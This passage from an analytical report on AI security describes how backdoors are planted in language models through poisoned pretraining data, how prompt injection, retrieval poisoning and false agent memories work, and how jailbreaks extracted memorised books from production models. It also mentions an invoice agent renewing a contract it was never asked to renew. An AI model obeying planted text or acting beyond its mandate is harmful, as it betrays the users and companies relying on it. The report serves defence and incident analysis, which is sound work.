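| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, and the first round made the attack more effective. Before that round, the models had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and the attack rarely worked. Afterwards, it worked on 92.0 percent of the file-path prompts for the largest model, and two more rounds of clean fine-tuning hardly changed that rate.

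The most effective poison was ordinary prose that presented the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software change. Sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the rule were much less effective, at 3.2 percent for the largest model with the file-path trigger. This makes it harder to filter out poison by searching for text that looks like an attack.

The attack needed far more poison than the gibberish experiment. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. But Hu and colleagues trained only one model at that level, and another with twenty times as much poison produced the command less often, on 0.8 percent of prompts, so these small figures are weak evidence of anything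 except that the backdoor persisted.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every set-up. That may be true, but it is a long extrapolation from 4 billion weights. Every model also learned only one fixed command, and nobody has shown that poisoned pretraining data can teach an agent to adapt an attack to the system it is running in.

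### The two stages compared

| | Training-time risks | Deployment risks |
|---|---|---|
| What is altered | The weights | The context, or the tools and permissions around the model |
| Access an attacker needs | A way to put text into the training data, or to change or supply the model | A way to reach what the model reads, such as an email address or a web page, or a user account |
| How long the change lasts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Often one session, but longer if software stores the text |
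| How many customers it reaches | Everyone who uses those weights | Usually one company, or more if several share a source or tool |
| Who can detect it | Mainly the developer, who has the data and the weights | The deploying company, if it logs contexts and tool calls |
| Who can repair it | Whoever trains the weights, though a customer can switch models | Usually the deploying company, by removing text or narrowing access |
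| Whether testing before release can reveal it | Rarely, for a backdoor with an unknown trigger; sometimes, for memorised text | Partly: tests can show how readily the model obeys planted text, but not what a particular customer will connect it to |

The last row is the most discouraging for training-time risks. In Hu and colleagues' tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by trying every possible sequence, since even a three-token trigger drawn from a list of 100,000 tokens could be any of 10¹⁵. Vassilev and colleagues mention research on detecting backdoors by examining the model's internals, but this requires access to the weights.

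Problems are easier to detect during deployment only if the company keeps the right records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop in May 2026, where participants warned that conventional monitoring may miss both prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. The workshop's report stresses detailed records of models, data sources and outside suppliers. Harrow, for example, would need to record which version of the model handled each email. If its agent began misbehaving on the day the provider released a new version, Harrow would have reason to suspect the weights.

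### A backdoor planted in training and triggered in use

Suppose Harrow's agent runs on a backdoored model, and an attacker sends it an email containing the trigger, a meaningless string of characters. The agent then sends the attacker a stranger's file. This counts as prompt injection, but the string contains no instruction and would have no effect on a clean model. Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to unpoisoned models, which never produced the harmful command.

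An investigator could use the same comparison, running the email through a different model to see whether the behaviour disappears. This isn't conclusive, because a model from another developer may be better at resisting injection. But if the suspicious text is meaningless and only one model reacts to it, a backdoor becomes a serious possibility.

An honest employee can set off the backdoor with the file-path trigger by asking for help with an ordinary file, without any injection. Blocking an email sender would not help, and Harrow would have to replace the model. This is a training-time risk because the weights need repair. Timing alone doesn't settle the classification, since the attacker acted before release and the harm came afterwards.

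### Training data extracted from a deployed model

Extraction also spans both stages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of particular training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction is getting such a sequence out. A common test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. The chance that it does so in one attempt is the product of the 50 token probabilities:

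P(suffix | prefix) = ∏ P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model generates the whole suffix about 61 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial systems can reproduce long passages of books they were trained on. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak and produced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent after a jailbreak that took 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts and stopped at the end of the first chapter.

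These were the best results, with settings chosen separately for each model. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments yielded 10 percent of the text or less. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, in whole or in quotation, so the study shows little about whether a model would reproduce a private letter that appeared there once.

A model can reproduce text exactly without having memorised it, because it may have copied the text from the prompt or the text may be easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the passage with similar text that the model can't have seen in training. Reproduction counts as extraction only if the passage is more probable than a threshold set from that unseen text. Harrow would need this comparison if a chatbot produced one of Harrow's standard refusal letters,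 since insurers' letters are much alike.

Vassilev and colleagues correctly describe the extraction of training data as an attack on deployed models, because the attacker needs only query access. But extraction does not change the model. If the provider filters out one output, the memorised text remains in the weights, and anyone who gets round the filter can still extract it. A German court has held that memorised text in a model can itself be an infringing copy, regardless of any output. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published.

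### Fine-tuning on company records

Fine-tuning a model carries training-time risks, even during deployment, because it changes the model's weights. For example, two years after a model's release, while it is answering customers every day, Harrow could fine-tune it on 24,000 old claims letters so that it writes in the company's style.

The archive's permission checks no longer apply to anything the model memorises. Any clerk who uses the model may be able to get details from letters he isn't allowed to open, and customers may be able to as well if Harrow uses the model in its support agent. If Harrow later deletes a letter from the archive, that doesn't remove the letter's influence on the model's weights.

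Poisoning is possible too, since some of those letters came from outsiders. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a training set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals, or 2 percent, was enough to make the model comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained a trigger and almost none that didn't. A fraudster is unlikely to have 90 letters in Harrow's files, but a dishonest contractor who prepares the examples could plausibly poison that many.

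One protection is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M the training procedure and S any set of possible outcomes. The guarantee is:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 1, adding or removing one letter changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. Small values of ε tend to make models less accurate, so practitioners often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. That value allows a factor of more than 300 million, although the actual protection may be much better than this worst case.

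Harrow still has the original model, so it can remove the offending letters and fine-tune again, a simpler remedy that its provider's other customers lack. Methods that try to remove a record's influence without retraining take less computation but give weaker guarantees.

### Poisoned retrieval documents

Engineers also use the term "poisoning" when an attacker plants documents in the collection that an assistant searches. Although the term is associated with training, this attack doesn't change the model's weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites the PoisonedRAG attack, in which planting five malicious documents per question made the assistant give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 percent of the time.

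A planted document's vector must be close enough to the question's for the search software to retrieve it, and its text must then lead the model to the wrong answer. A false statement alone can do this, which is deception, like the doctored bank statement, rather than prompt injection. For example, if a planted page on Harrow's shared drive states that storm cover includes garden sheds, the assistant will repeat it as fact.

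Five documents planted in a company's search index affect one question at that company, and an attacker who wanted to corrupt 200 answers would need about 1,000 of them. The 250 documents in the training data create a backdoor in the model's weights, which goes to every customer and works in any conversation where the trigger appears. The documents in the index are also much easier to remove than a backdoor. Harrow can often find them by checking which passages the harness retrieved for the bad answer, and it can then delete them and rebuild the index the same day.

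The planted page may have sat on the drive for a year before anyone asked about sheds, so a long delay between the attack and the harm doesn't make something a training-time risk.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Some harnesses give an agent a long-term memory, a store of notes that the agent writes for itself. The harness adds the relevant notes to the agent's context in later sessions.

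Suppose a customer emails Harrow claiming that a manager has agreed to approve all storm refunds without checks. The agent doesn't pay the customer, but it saves the claim as a note. Three weeks later it reads the note while handling another customer's email and pays a refund it should have questioned. An investigator who looked only at the second email would find nothing wrong with it. The note may also no longer say that the claim came from a customer, so it looks like the agent's own record of company policy.

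Whether an arbitrary person on the web can attack an agent's memory or retrieval collection depends on the system. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind and describe them as requiring access that such a person lacks. But anyone can email Harrow's agent, so if it decides for itself what to save, anyone can try to write to its memory.

Like a change in the weights, a false memory lasts from one session to the next and affects people who never saw the original text. But Harrow can read, trace and delete a false memory. Harrow would also have to look for later notes that the agent based on it, and perhaps restore the whole memory from a backup made before the customer's email arrived.

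### Calendar time or the thing altered

Separating training-time risks from deployment risks by calendar time works well enough when one company finishes a model before another buys and uses it. It misclassifies the risk from Harrow's fine-tuning, which happens during deployment but leaves private data in the weights. It is also hard to apply to a provider that retrains its model every month, because training and deployment overlap.

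Asking what was altered is more useful in all these cases. Harrow can read a planted document or a false memory, see who wrote it and delete it without touching anything else. It can't do this with weights, because one letter's influence is spread over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. A change in the weights is also copied along with the model, while a note in Harrow's memory store stays at Harrow unless someone shares it.

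A security manager could object that she needs to know who can fix a problem, and that whether it is in the weights or in text is a poor guide to that. Harrow can fix a problem in the weights of its own fine-tuned model by retraining it this week. If a tool supplier puts a malicious description into the context of a thousand companies' agents, the problem is only text, but Harrow can't correct it on the supplier's server.

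This is a good objection, and it means that an incident report should name both the altered part and who controls it. The date of an attack is an even worse guide to who can fix the damage, so the objection doesn't make timing the main distinction again. The distinction between weights and text also still matters, because Harrow can disconnect the bad tool in a minute, but to remove one letter from a model it fully controls, it has to retrain the model and test the result.

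For some purposes, neither line is the right one. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance on incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance treats actions caused by either prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed by an adversary. This grouping makes sense for deciding whether the agent departed from its mandate on its own. Harrow would still have to find out which of the two caused the action to know whether to delete an email or replace a model.

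### How the stages affect each other

A model's output depends on both its weights and its context, so both contribute to any harmful action. When a planted email succeeds, the attacker has changed only the context, but the email worked because of how the developer trained the model. Training against injection makes these attacks succeed less often. Harrow doesn't control that training, but it decides what the agent is able to do if it obeys injected instructions.

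The expected loss from a prompt injection depends on how often the model obeys it and how much the agent is allowed to pay. As a rough example, suppose a planted email gets the agent to pay a false refund 2 percent of the time, and the most it can pay is £200. The expected loss is then at most £4 per email. A better-trained model that obeys 0.5 percent of the time would reduce this to £1, as would keeping the old model and limiting refunds to £50.

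The limit also holds if the 2 percent figure is wrong. A backdoored model might resist nearly every planted email in a test and still obey almost every one that contains its trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on an agent's actions. They argue that the agent must issue a command whatever the trigger is, and other software can check that command before it runs.

Poisoning during training can also lead to a data leak during deployment. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes earlier work in which poisoned pretraining data led models to reveal private text from their context. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Harrow when he plants the poison, because Harrow supplies the valuable data later, when it connects the model to its claims files.

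Text from deployment can also end up in training. If Harrow fine-tunes a model on its agent's logs, every email the agent has read may become training data. A planted email that failed as an attack in March could then affect the model's weights in June, and deleting it from the mailbox would not reverse that effect.

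## How often these risks cause real incidents

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works when someone tries it. A company also needs to know how often people try, and how often its systems fail without an attack. Published figures tend to mix demonstrations, attempts and losses. EchoLeak, for example, was a demonstration by researchers. An instruction hidden on a web page is only an attempt unless an agent obeys it. The Salesloft Drift thefts were confirmed breaches at hundreds of companies, although the thieves didn't have to fool a model.

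### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications used to depend entirely on practitioners' votes. The 2026 edition, dated 3 August, also used records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that his team gathered 7,714 records and built classifiers to read them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort into categories, while 1,075 (14 percent) had too little.

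The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident records for one-quarter. The project leaders said they did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgement. The ranking came out as follows:

| 2026 | Category | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
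| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | compromised models, data or components from suppliers | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | corrupted training, fine-tuning or retrieval data | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
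| 7 | Misinformation | wrong or unsupported output that people or software act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | disclosure of instructions and tool definitions meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | flaws in the search that selects text for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | software using a model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, and improper output handling fell the most, by five, even though OWASP had widened that category. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created one of OWASP's tools, told ReversingLabs that the category fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A lower rank therefore doesn't mean fewer incidents.

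Voters' rankings closely matched the incident records on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The two differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom and the records alone would have placed near the top, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The records suggest that such failures are common, but incident counts don't show how much each failure cost.

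These categories match the four risks at Harrow only loosely. Misinformation covers false output, which is one form of malfunction, and excessive agency can lead to privilege abuse. OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't require an attacker. The list covers the model as a component inside an application. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that OWASP puts the risks of a model with tools and memory in a separate list for agents, so Harrow's support agent would need both lists.

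Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system with less agency is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. That is an argument against limiting agency as a remedy, but it isn't evidence about how often excessive agency has contributed to damage.

### What OWASP counted as an incident

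A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, including some that researchers reported without anyone having suffered a loss, as with EchoLeak. A flaw that attackers used against 700 companies might appear as only one entry. If Harrow's agent sent a medical report to the wrong customer, the event would probably not appear in any public database. OWASP's figures therefore show how often someone published a flaw or harm of each kind, and can't be converted into a rate of losses per company.

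The weighting is also less simple than it sounds. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incident records alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. Suppose OWASP had averaged the ranks, and injection came eleventh in the records:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If OWASP had averaged plain ranks, sensitive information disclosure, which placed similarly in the votes and the records, would have come first with an average of about 2. OWASP must therefore have combined something else. If it used vote shares, for example, a large enough lead in the votes could have kept prompt injection first.

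### Why so few records of injection

OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to good defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. By this explanation, injection would cause many more incidents if companies weakened their defences.

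This is plausible for the best-defended products, since the strongest models now resist nearly all attacks in some tests. But OWASP would also have found a low count if attacks were rare. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be growing more common unless controls outside the model stop them. Many companies lack such controls. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40 percent of organisations in IBM's 2026 breach study said they used access controls on their AI. Security teams also work hard to prevent disclosure of sensitive information, yet it still ranks high in the incident records.

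The number of recorded injections, R, is the product of four quantities:

R = N × a × s × d

N is the number of agents exposed to outsiders' text, a is the average number of attempts on each, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and d is the share of successes that someone notices, publishes and labels as injection. OWASP's explanation is that s is low. Very different situations can produce the same R, as these invented figures show:

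| Situation | Attempts (N × a) | Success rate (s) | Successes | Share recorded (d) | Records (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences work well | 500,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Most successes go unrecorded | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Attackers rarely bother | 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Under-reporting would make d small. Many victims might never notice a leak, because an agent can send data out and still give a harmless-looking answer, as it usually did in the *Silent Egress* experiment. A company that did notice would have little reason to report the leak to a vulnerability database, particularly if the fault lay in its own settings rather than in a product that others use.

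Misclassification would also lower d. EchoLeak began with prompt injection, exposed sensitive information, and relied on software loading an image address from the model's output, which Invicti notes now counts as improper output handling. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one category, they could have counted incidents like this under other risks instead of prompt injection. Injections may also be overrepresented among the 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort, because identifying an injection requires details of what the model read.

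Attackers may prefer easier routes than prompt injection. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. An attacker who holds a valid token, as in the Drift case, doesn't need to trick an AI agent with an email.

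Practitioners may also overrate injection. It is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models, and people may vote for the risk they hear about most. Mend.io argues that practitioners pay more attention to attacks than to failures without an attacker. Patel said that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the records show what has gone wrong. If voters were ranking injection by how bad it could be, they could be right to put it first even though it seldom happens.

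### Data that would separate the explanations

More entries in the same databases would not settle the question. Researchers would need to measure the four quantities separately:

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence works | Success rates at well and poorly defended companies facing similar attempts | Many successes at the poorly defended companies and few at the others |
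| Under-reporting | Past injections found by searching the logs of randomly chosen companies | Many more than the companies had reported |
| Misclassification | A sample of OWASP's records, reread by people who may give each several labels | Injection turns up often in records filed under other risks |
| Easier routes | Attacks on decoy companies that have both a weak agent and an exposed password | Attackers use the password and ignore the agent |
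| Overrated risk | Frequency and cost of successes at poorly defended companies with good logs | Few successes, and little damage from them |

Decoys would have to stay in place for some time, because attackers' preferences could change as more companies give agents access to money and files.

Two overlapping lists of incidents could give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose an insurer knows of n₁ = 60 injection losses in a year, a regulator knows of n₂ = 40, and m = 12 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the regulator's list is a fair sample, and the insurer has found 12 of its 40 cases, or 30 percent. The estimated total is:

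n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different cases, so 112 would be on neither. However, the lists would probably not be independent, because large losses are more likely to reach both the insurer and the regulator. That would make the estimate too low.

### Planted text on the open web

Researchers can observe attempts more easily than successes, because anyone can read a public web page. In 2026 Google published a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases common in known injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and whether it fit the page, and people reviewed the results.

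Most of the text that matched the phrases was harmless, such as research papers and articles explaining prompt injection. Among the real attempts to influence a model, Google found these main types:

- Pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance from site owners on what a summary of their page should include.
- Promotion, in which a business tries to get assistants to recommend it over competitors.
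- Deterrence, including a page that sent AI readers to an endless stream of text.
- Malicious instructions to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine.

The first four don't all count as injection under the usual definition. A site owner may reasonably ask for context in a summary, but has no authority to decide which business a stranger's assistant recommends.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and its example came from a site owner running an experiment. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025, and thought a simple command to delete files was unlikely to work.

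Malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search also missed unfamiliar wording, so it may have missed the most skilful attacks. It didn't cover most social media or any private email, the channel that matters most for Harrow's support agent.

Google's explanation supports the idea that attackers have preferred easier methods. Google says that criminals weigh effort against reward, that injection used to be difficult, and that compromised AI systems often couldn't reliably carry out the harmful action. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The evidence for that change is still weaker than the evidence that most text planted on public pages up to February 2026 was unsophisticated.

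Other security companies have found clearer cases of criminal intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes planted texts that Forcepoint found, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions from human visitors, so these were probably not pranks.

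Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported finding text planted on web pages in its own monitoring data, including the first case it had observed of text meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. This matters to companies that use models for moderation because one wrong approval may achieve the attacker's goal.

Even a fully malicious page proves only that someone attempted an attack. An investigator would need the agent's log to confirm that the attack succeeded, and evidence such as a payment or a missing file to confirm a loss. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani pointed out that the harm depends on the agent's privileges, and that an assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. Google's results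 show that these traps exist and suggest that they are increasing, but an agent could still visit a great many pages without meeting one.

### AI in IBM's breach study

Breach reports start from known harm, so they come closer to measuring losses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2026 draws on interviews and covers 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026 (Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The Ponemon Institute did the research with IBM.

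Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how common AI breaches are among companies in general. In the 2025 edition, 13 percent of the organisations reported a breach related to their AI models, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. If 2 percent of all companies had a breach that year (an invented figure), and IBM's sample was typical of those companies, then about 0.26 percent of all companies would have had a breach involving their AI models.

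IBM's most quoted finding for 2026 is that 92 percent of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked adequate access controls for their AI. That figure means little without knowing how many others lacked them too. If the 40 percent who reported using such controls represent the whole sample, then 60 percent had none, and the risk of an AI-related incident without controls, divided by the risk with them, was:

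(0.92 / 0.60) / (0.08 / 0.40) ≈ 7.7

The comparison behind the sevenfold difference is rough, which weakens it as a reason to install access controls. A company may report using controls that an attack later shows to be inadequate, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Organisations that manage access carefully may also take other precautions that prevent breaches.

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) reports that attacks seldom began with the model. At roughly a fifth of the affected companies, attackers got in through an API, a linked application or a badly configured cloud service. This supports the idea that attackers often use ordinary weaknesses, although the figure doesn't show how attacks began at the other four-fifths.

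### Employees' use of AI in Verizon's report

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger sample, which Verdict reports as 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches. The report came out in May 2026, but Verizon says it uses data from 2025, which predates the newest models and many of the agents companies now run.

Verizon's clearest evidence on deployed AI concerns employees who paste company data into outside services. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites a finding that 67 percent of users reach AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. Unapproved use of AI, often called shadow AI, had become the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Users submitted source code more often than any other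 type of data.

Source code pasted into an unapproved service has already leaked, so these figures are better evidence of actual leaks than any count of planted web pages. They don't show how many leaks led to a financial loss, and some non-corporate accounts are authorised.

Verizon's report says that 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", as quoted by Data Privacy + Security Insider. Verizon's press release wrongly presents this widely repeated number as the use of unapproved AI, which it says tripled to 45 percent. Someone who uses Harrow's approved assistant every day would count towards the 45 percent. If the 67 percent figure for non-corporate accounts applies to the same users, about 30 percent of employees regularly use AI through such accounts (0.45 × 0.67).

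The report also has a section on attackers who use AI, but this isn't evidence about attacks on companies' AI systems. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) says that Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers, and that the median attacker used AI for 15 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, for example, hasn't attacked Harrow's support agent, even if the email arrives in the agent's inbox.

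### Surveys that find an "agent incident" at most firms

Security vendors also run surveys, and some claim that most firms have had an incident involving an AI agent. Such a claim can be true and still mean very little, because "incident" may cover anything from a stolen database to an odd reply that an employee corrected. Suppose an agent does something unexpected once in 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives its agents 20,000 tasks a year. The chance of at least one such event is:

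1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

By this definition, 86 percent of firms like this one would have an agent incident every year, even if none of them lost any money.

Who answers a survey can distort the result just as much. Suppose a survey about agent security invites 1,000 firms, 200 of which have had a serious incident. If 50 percent of the firms with an incident answer, but only 10 percent of the others do, the survey gets 100 answers from firms with an incident and 80 from firms without one. About 56 percent of the answers would report an incident, although the true rate is 20 percent. A larger sample would not correct this, because firms with an incident would still be more likely to answer.

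In McKinsey's 2026 survey, fewer than half of respondents, even at large companies, said their organisation was scaling agents. A vendor that reports agent incidents at most firms must therefore have included pilot projects, surveyed mainly firms that already use agents, or counted other software as agents.

Respondents to vendor surveys may not know what caused the incidents they report. If an agent sent the wrong file, a manager may remember it as an attack, a leak or a fault, and few managers will have read the log. The vendor usually sells a product for the problem it asks about, and its marketing staff may write the questions and choose which answers to publish. IBM and Verizon also sell security services, but their reports describe their samples, and IBM's starts with organisations known to have had a breach.

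A vendor could make its survey far more useful by asking each firm how many agents it ran, how many tasks those agents carried out and how many incidents cost more than a stated sum. It could then ask for the log or invoice for a random sample of cases.

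## Limiting what a misled or faulty agent can do

Since any model will sometimes be misled or wrong, a company should decide in advance how much damage a wrong output is allowed to do. It can enforce that decision with deterministic safeguards, which are limits written in ordinary code, such as Harrow's £200 cap on refunds.

David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. Suppose Harrow's agent handles 2,000 emails a day and can pay one refund per email. An attacker who controlled all its output could take £400,000 in a day. If the payment software also limited total refunds to £3,000 a day, the attacker could take no more than that, but on a busy day some honest customers would have to wait for their money.

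### Credentials that expire with the task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how a company can use token exchange to give an agent access for one task at a time. The harness exchanges an initial token, which can record the task, for a short-lived credential that works for only one resource and action. The credentials stay out of the model's context, so planted text can't make the model reveal them.

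The Australian Signals Directorate says companies should revoke an agent's extra rights as soon as a subtask ends, check permissions at every request, and never let agents change their own privileges.

For each email, Harrow could issue a credential that opens only the sender's file and lasts ten minutes. But the program that issues these credentials needs authority over every file, so Harrow would have to guard it at least as carefully as it guarded the old service account.

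A narrow credential can still allow the wrong action. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. A credential to pay that supplier would allow the renewal, while one tied to a specific approved invoice would block it.

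### Dropping to the writer's privileges

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If P(x) is the set of actions that x may take, an agent working for user u that has read text by writers w₁ to wₙ may take only the actions in

P(agent) ∩ P(u) ∩ P(w₁) ∩ … ∩ P(wₙ)

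After reading a customer's email, Harrow's agent could be limited to actions the customer is allowed to take herself. It could open her file and tell her what it says, but it couldn't open anyone else's. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its privileges on their behalf. Taken strictly, the rule also stops the agent from paying refunds, since a customer can't pay herself from Harrow's account. The agent could only pass her request to a program that decides without reading her email.

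The rule is harder to apply when a file has several authors. A claims file might contain letters from a garage, a surveyor and a neighbour. The garage has no right to see the claimant's medical report, so an agent that read the garage's letter would lose access to the report. Harrow would have to process each letter separately or allow exceptions. The harness also has to identify who wrote each passage, which is difficult if a customer forwards an email or pastes in someone else's words.

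### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Unlike Willison's third condition, property C includes changes, so the rule also covers false refunds and deleted records. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

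| Pair | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has constructed |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | It runs in an isolated browser without saved sessions and has little access to private data |
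| B and C | A coding agent that can change internal systems | Software filters what it reads according to who wrote it |

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private data.

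Harrow's original support agent has all three properties, so it breaks the rule. The rule is easy to remember and check, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that can pay £5 and one that can pay £5 million. The pair B and C also depends on how well a company chooses whom to trust. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read only messages from trustworthy senders such as close friends, but a friend can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, invented answers or excessive privileges.

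### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
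|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | Separate models read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for one document wrong |
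| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

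A fixed plan protects the choice of actions more than their content. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send one email. Planted text in the calendar can't add a second email, but it can change what the planned email says. Even a short list of tools can be dangerous if the plan leaves their arguments open. An assistant limited to finding and moving files could be led to find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

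An agent that follows a fixed plan can't change course when it learns something. For example, an agent that writes database queries without seeing the results can't tell whether the queries answer the question.

### How CaMeL works

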